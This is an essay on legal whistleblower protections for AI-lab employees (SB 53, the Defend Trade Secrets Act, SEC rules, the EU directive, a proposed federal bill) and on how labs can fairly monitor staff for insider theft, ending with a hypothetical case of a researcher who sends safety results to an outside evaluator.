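SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, is the only one of these laws written for AI labs. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as having passed that threshold as of January 2026, though other leading labs probably have since.

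Any employee in California can report a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about a lab's safety measures. But only "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI points out that such incidents include some thefts of model weights, so a broad reading would cover much of the security team, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. No court has settled the question, so an engineer who works on products has to decide whether to report without knowing if the law protects them.

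The risk must also be catastrophic. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, this means a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in particular ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, and that a cyberattack by a model under human direction doesn't count at any scale. A researcher with one alarming test result will rarely be able to quantify the potential harm.

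Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The statute's text on FindLaw requires the lab to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and to share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone whom the report accuses. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief. LawAI warns that a sincere employee who falls short of that standard would have no claim under this part of the law if the lab identified and punished them.

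SB 53's burden of proof is probably its most useful feature in a dispute. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a case that shows how hard such disputes are to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A lab is in a much stronger position under SB 53 if it can show that it fired other people for the same conduct. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater risk to a lab.

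Contractors can't rely on SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses the fear that handing over a confidential document amounts to theft. It gives people immunity from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't stop an employer from firing them, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the document. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal.

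The SEC's rule bars anyone from impeding a report to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a form it made witnesses sign in some internal investigations. The form warned them that they could be fired for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody the form had actually stopped from reporting. A lab's security team could easily write the same kind of form just to stop anyone from warning a suspect.

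OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC under this rule in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024). OpenAI told senators later that month that its handbook lets employees report to any government agency.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. That could help someone like the researcher who copied forty test reports on a Sunday, provided the reports showed a breach of the Act and went to a recipient the directive lists. It is unlikely to help an engineer whose employment contract is governed by California law.

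None of these whistleblower laws limits what a lab may record. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, and California's privacy law has given employees a similar right to notice since 2020. These notice laws let a lab monitor almost anything on its own systems as long as it tells staff. Under EU data law, which is stricter, an employer needs a specific purpose for monitoring, may collect only what that purpose requires, and generally can't leave a decision as serious as a dismissal to software alone.

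### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would not have to show that the danger could kill a minimum number of people or that anyone broke a law. The bill also covers "AI security vulnerabilities", meaning lapses that could let someone steal the technology. That would seem to include the subject of the memo Aschenbrenner says he wrote, which warned that OpenAI's weights were exposed to espionage.

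In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in a version that also covers contractors (Sayidali and colleagues). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Banks and utilities were still trying to add a provision of their own in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, still listed passing the AI act among its campaigns in October.

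SB 53 may not last in its present form either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The final wording would determine how much of SB 53's whistleblower section survived.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal act, even if passed, could leave out evaluators whom labs hire to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI law. They wrote the analysis for AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection, but the gap for evaluators is clear, and it matters because evaluators are often the first people outside a lab to learn that a model is dangerous. US law also gives little protection to employees who talk to such evaluators, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's 2026 dismissals.

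### Limit, explain, then record

A lab can do much more than these laws require. It should start with structural controls, such as limits on access to the weights, because each one reduces the amount of behaviour it has to monitor. The evidence for this is mainly arithmetic and the judgement of RAND's experts, since nobody has run a field trial. Structural controls improve security but make research harder, so the lab should build replacement tools for its safety researchers before it restricts their access to the weights.

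The next step is to tell staff what the lab records and why. Someone who knows that the lab logs every transfer to an outside address can ask before sending a file. The evidence that openness makes monitoring seem fairer is mostly correlational, though Greenberg's pay-cut study supports careful explanation.

Notice can also warn a spy. This probably does little harm if the lab describes only the kinds of records it keeps, because any competent spy will assume that it logs file transfers. Publishing the alert thresholds would do much more harm. The decision is harder when the lab wants to watch a particular suspect more closely without telling them. The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings also bind Britain, considered covert workplace monitoring in 2019. A Spanish supermarket that had lost a lot of stock hid cameras over its tills for ten days. The court accepted the lack of notice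 because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft and had kept the filming short. A lab could adopt the same conditions for covert monitoring and also require approval from someone outside the suspect's chain of command.

A notice should also cover the right to report. SB 53 requires labs to display its protections at work or send them to covered employees every year. Even agencies with many lawyers can leave such information out. Wagner (2026) reported in *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* that a watchdog had found the required wording missing from the NSA's secrecy agreements. Senator Warren's office asked OpenAI which document applies if the handbook permits a disclosure and the employment contract forbids it. Every lab should answer that question in its notice.

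Collecting less is harder, because nobody knows in advance which record will matter. Alge's experiment with temporary workers suggests that people accept monitoring more readily when it is limited to their work, and the FDA's screenshots show what a broad search can collect. But a lab that recorded only access to weights and other sensitive files would have missed the questions that Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal AI tool.

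A lab could keep more private records for less time. Convicting Ding required Google's old transfer logs. If Google had deleted them after a year, it would have lost the records of his first seven months of uploads by the time it looked. File-transfer logs reveal fairly little about a person's life, so a lab can justify keeping them for several years. It could delete messages and AI queries after a few weeks unless two people from different departments approved keeping them for a named investigation. The shorter period would help a patient spy, which is a real loss to security. The lab would have to judge whether old messages help catch enough spies to justify storing everyone's.

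### Somewhere safe to report

A reporting channel works better when staff can reach it without using a device the lab monitors. OpenAI introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, and SB 53 now requires large labs to offer covered employees a similar channel. The law also requires the lab to send monthly updates to the person who reported, whom it can't identify, so a simple drop box isn't enough. A website run by an outside company can deliver these updates by giving each person a case number and a password.

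The main evidence for anonymous reporting channels comes from what people say they would do, as in Curtis and Taylor's experiment with auditors. Even with such a channel, access logs can help reveal who wrote a complaint. If it quotes a document that only 12 people have opened, the logs narrow the suspects to those 12, however carefully the reporting website hides the sender's address.

The lab can keep its logs separate from the complaint, though it can't solve this problem by switching them off. The outside company could pass on a summary without quotations or dates, and go back to the person who complained with questions. The lab could also record every search of its own logs, and have someone outside the security team check whether anyone had looked up who opened the document. Investigators would get less detail, and might take longer to confirm a true report.

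A spy could also abuse the channel by filing a false report about a suspicious colleague and then using the monthly updates to follow the investigation. Updates should therefore say what stage the case has reached and what the lab has done about the problem, without describing its methods.

Reports about colleagues need a different approach. Someone who notices that a teammate is in debt, or under pressure from relatives abroad, may hesitate to tell a department that could end the teammate's career, but might tell someone who usually responds by offering help. CERT found that insider misbehaviour is less frequent where staff feel supported. This is weak evidence for the approach, but it would be inexpensive to try. The helper would have to say at the start that they pass signs of theft to the security team, because a promise of complete confidentiality would be false and dangerous.

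### Who decides, and how fast

FDA managers investigated the scientists who had accused them, and a lab should make that impossible. When an alert concerns someone who has complained about a manager, that manager shouldn't approve the monitoring, choose the search terms or read the results. In 2024, Anthropic applied part of this idea to complaints in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that officer.

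The case for independent investigators comes from institutional failures like the FDA's and from research on what people consider fair. No experiment shows how much independence improves the accuracy of leak investigations. An independent investigator also knows less about the work and is one more person who learns the lab's secrets. A lab could vet and appoint two or three investigators before it needs them, and have them answer to a board committee. An outside law firm is a weaker choice if it would also defend the lab against the employee's lawsuit.

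The investigator should then tell the employee what the lab thinks happened, listen to the answer and give written reasons for the decision. The employee may know something that isn't in the log, so a hearing can correct a false positive. Most of the research measures whether people feel heard, but a hearing can improve accuracy whether or not they do. The written reasons needn't reveal how the software works, because a statement such as "You sent this file to this address on Thursday" gives the employee enough to answer.

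A hearing and an appeal take time, and a thief with access may need only a few days. The lab can therefore suspend access before it judges the person. It should block what could cause irreversible harm, usually access to the weights and transfers to outside addresses, and copy the employee's work laptop before mentioning the alert. It then has time to hear the employee's side. The employee keeps their salary and as much of their ordinary work as possible, and nobody tells colleagues that the suspension means guilt.

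In the earlier example of a lab with 5,000 staff, about five innocent people a year reach a full investigation. If each loses all access for ten working days, they lose 50 days in total. If the lab blocks only the dangerous access and decides within two days, they lose at most ten days in total and can do much of their work in the meantime. They can then appeal to someone new while the block stays in place. The policy has to apply to executives as well, since they can do the most damage and find it easiest to get an exception.

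### Publishing the mistakes

Labs could also publish how many alerts their systems raise, how many lead to an investigation, and how many decisions they later reverse. Staff could use these figures to judge the system, and a board could see when the security team was accusing too many people. Senator Warren's office asked OpenAI for similar information about its hotline, including how many reports reached the board and whether anyone who made one was disciplined.

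There is almost no direct evidence that publishing such figures changes behaviour. The case for publishing them is that the public can't otherwise learn the error rate, which matters more to innocent employees than almost anything else about the system. The lab should define each outcome carefully and report it separately, because an employee it clears may be guilty and one who resigns during an investigation may be innocent.

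Delaney and colleagues propose reports on how labs use their own models, including insider-risk statistics. They recommend sending the insider section to regulators in confidence, because details of a lab's defences could guide a thief. Confidentiality is sensible for a breakdown by team or type of alert. A thief would learn very little from a single set of annual totals for the whole company, but if the numbers were very small, colleagues could work out who was behind them.

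A lab can publish how often its monitoring software raises false alarms without estimating how many thieves it misses. The lab can't measure misses well anyway, and telling staff that the software misses many thieves might weaken deterrence.

Government guidance could ask for such figures. In June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on reducing insider threats at AI contractors. Guidance that covers only theft would encourage labs to count the spies they catch without tracking how many people they wrongly accuse.

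### One alert, handled two ways

Suppose a researcher at a California lab tests a new model and finds that in 6 of 20 trials it gives dangerous help with a pathogen. The researcher's manager writes a summary for an outside evaluator and leaves those trials out, believing the test was faulty. The researcher objects by email and gets no answer. At 9.40 on Thursday evening the researcher sends the full results to the evaluator. The lab's contract lets the evaluator see summaries but not raw results, so the lab's monitoring software raises an alert.

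In the poor version, an analyst sees a researcher sending a restricted file to an outside address and asks the researcher's manager whether anyone approved it. The manager correctly says no. By midnight the researcher can't log in to anything. The security team searches a year of the researcher's messages and finds a joke about leaking, a conversation with a recruiter and several complaints about the manager. On Tuesday two investigators ask the researcher about loyalty and outside contacts without mentioning the file. The researcher doesn't know what the lab suspects and gives vague answers. On Friday the lab fires the researcher for mishandling information.

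This procedure is harsh and does little for security. In eight days, nobody has asked the evaluator to secure or delete the file. Nobody has checked whether the summary was wrong, so the lab may release a model that helps people make a pathogen. The researcher's teammates have learned not to email objections, because someone may later read them as a motive.

The better version starts with the same alert. The analyst immediately blocks the researcher's access to the weights and to outside addresses, but leaves all other access in place. The analyst then looks up the recipient, finds that it is an evaluator under contract with the lab, and asks it to lock the file and not share it. Because the file contains safety results, the case goes to an investigator who reports to the board committee. The manager doesn't learn of the case yet.

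On Friday morning the investigator copies the researcher's work laptop, checks the past month for other file transfers and finds none. The search doesn't include messages. The investigator then sends the researcher a short note identifying the file and where it went, and invites the researcher to explain that afternoon. The researcher shows the investigator the unanswered email.

The investigator now has two separate matters to settle. Sending the raw results broke the contract's rule, and according to the lab's records, three other people who made similar mistakes received a written warning. The researcher gets the same warning, with reasons and a right to appeal, and regains full access on Monday. The concern about the missing trials goes to the board committee, which asks another team to repeat the test before the model's release. If the original test was faulty, as the manager said, the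 repeat will show it, but the researcher still had good reason to ask about the missing trials.

The law would have only partly protected the researcher. An outside evaluator isn't on SB 53's list of recipients, and the trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers. If the researcher had sent the same file to the state attorney general, SB 53 might have applied, provided the researcher counted as a covered employee and had reasonable cause to think the danger was catastrophic. The email to the manager is more likely to be protected, because a manager is on the list. If the researcher sued over that email, the lab in the poor version would have to prove that it would have fired anyone who sent such a file, which would be very difficult given its own records of three warnings.

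Suppose the researcher is a thief who has used the evaluator's address as cover. The better procedure blocks further transfers just as quickly. Friday's check of the transfer log shows 900 files going to a private account, which gives the investigator grounds to widen the search, extend the suspension and call the police before any interview. The lab may still miss the thief if the earlier copying was done more than a month ago or on paper. Searching everyone's messages after every alert might catch a few more such thieves, but the lab would have to read the private correspondence of dozens of innocent employees each year.
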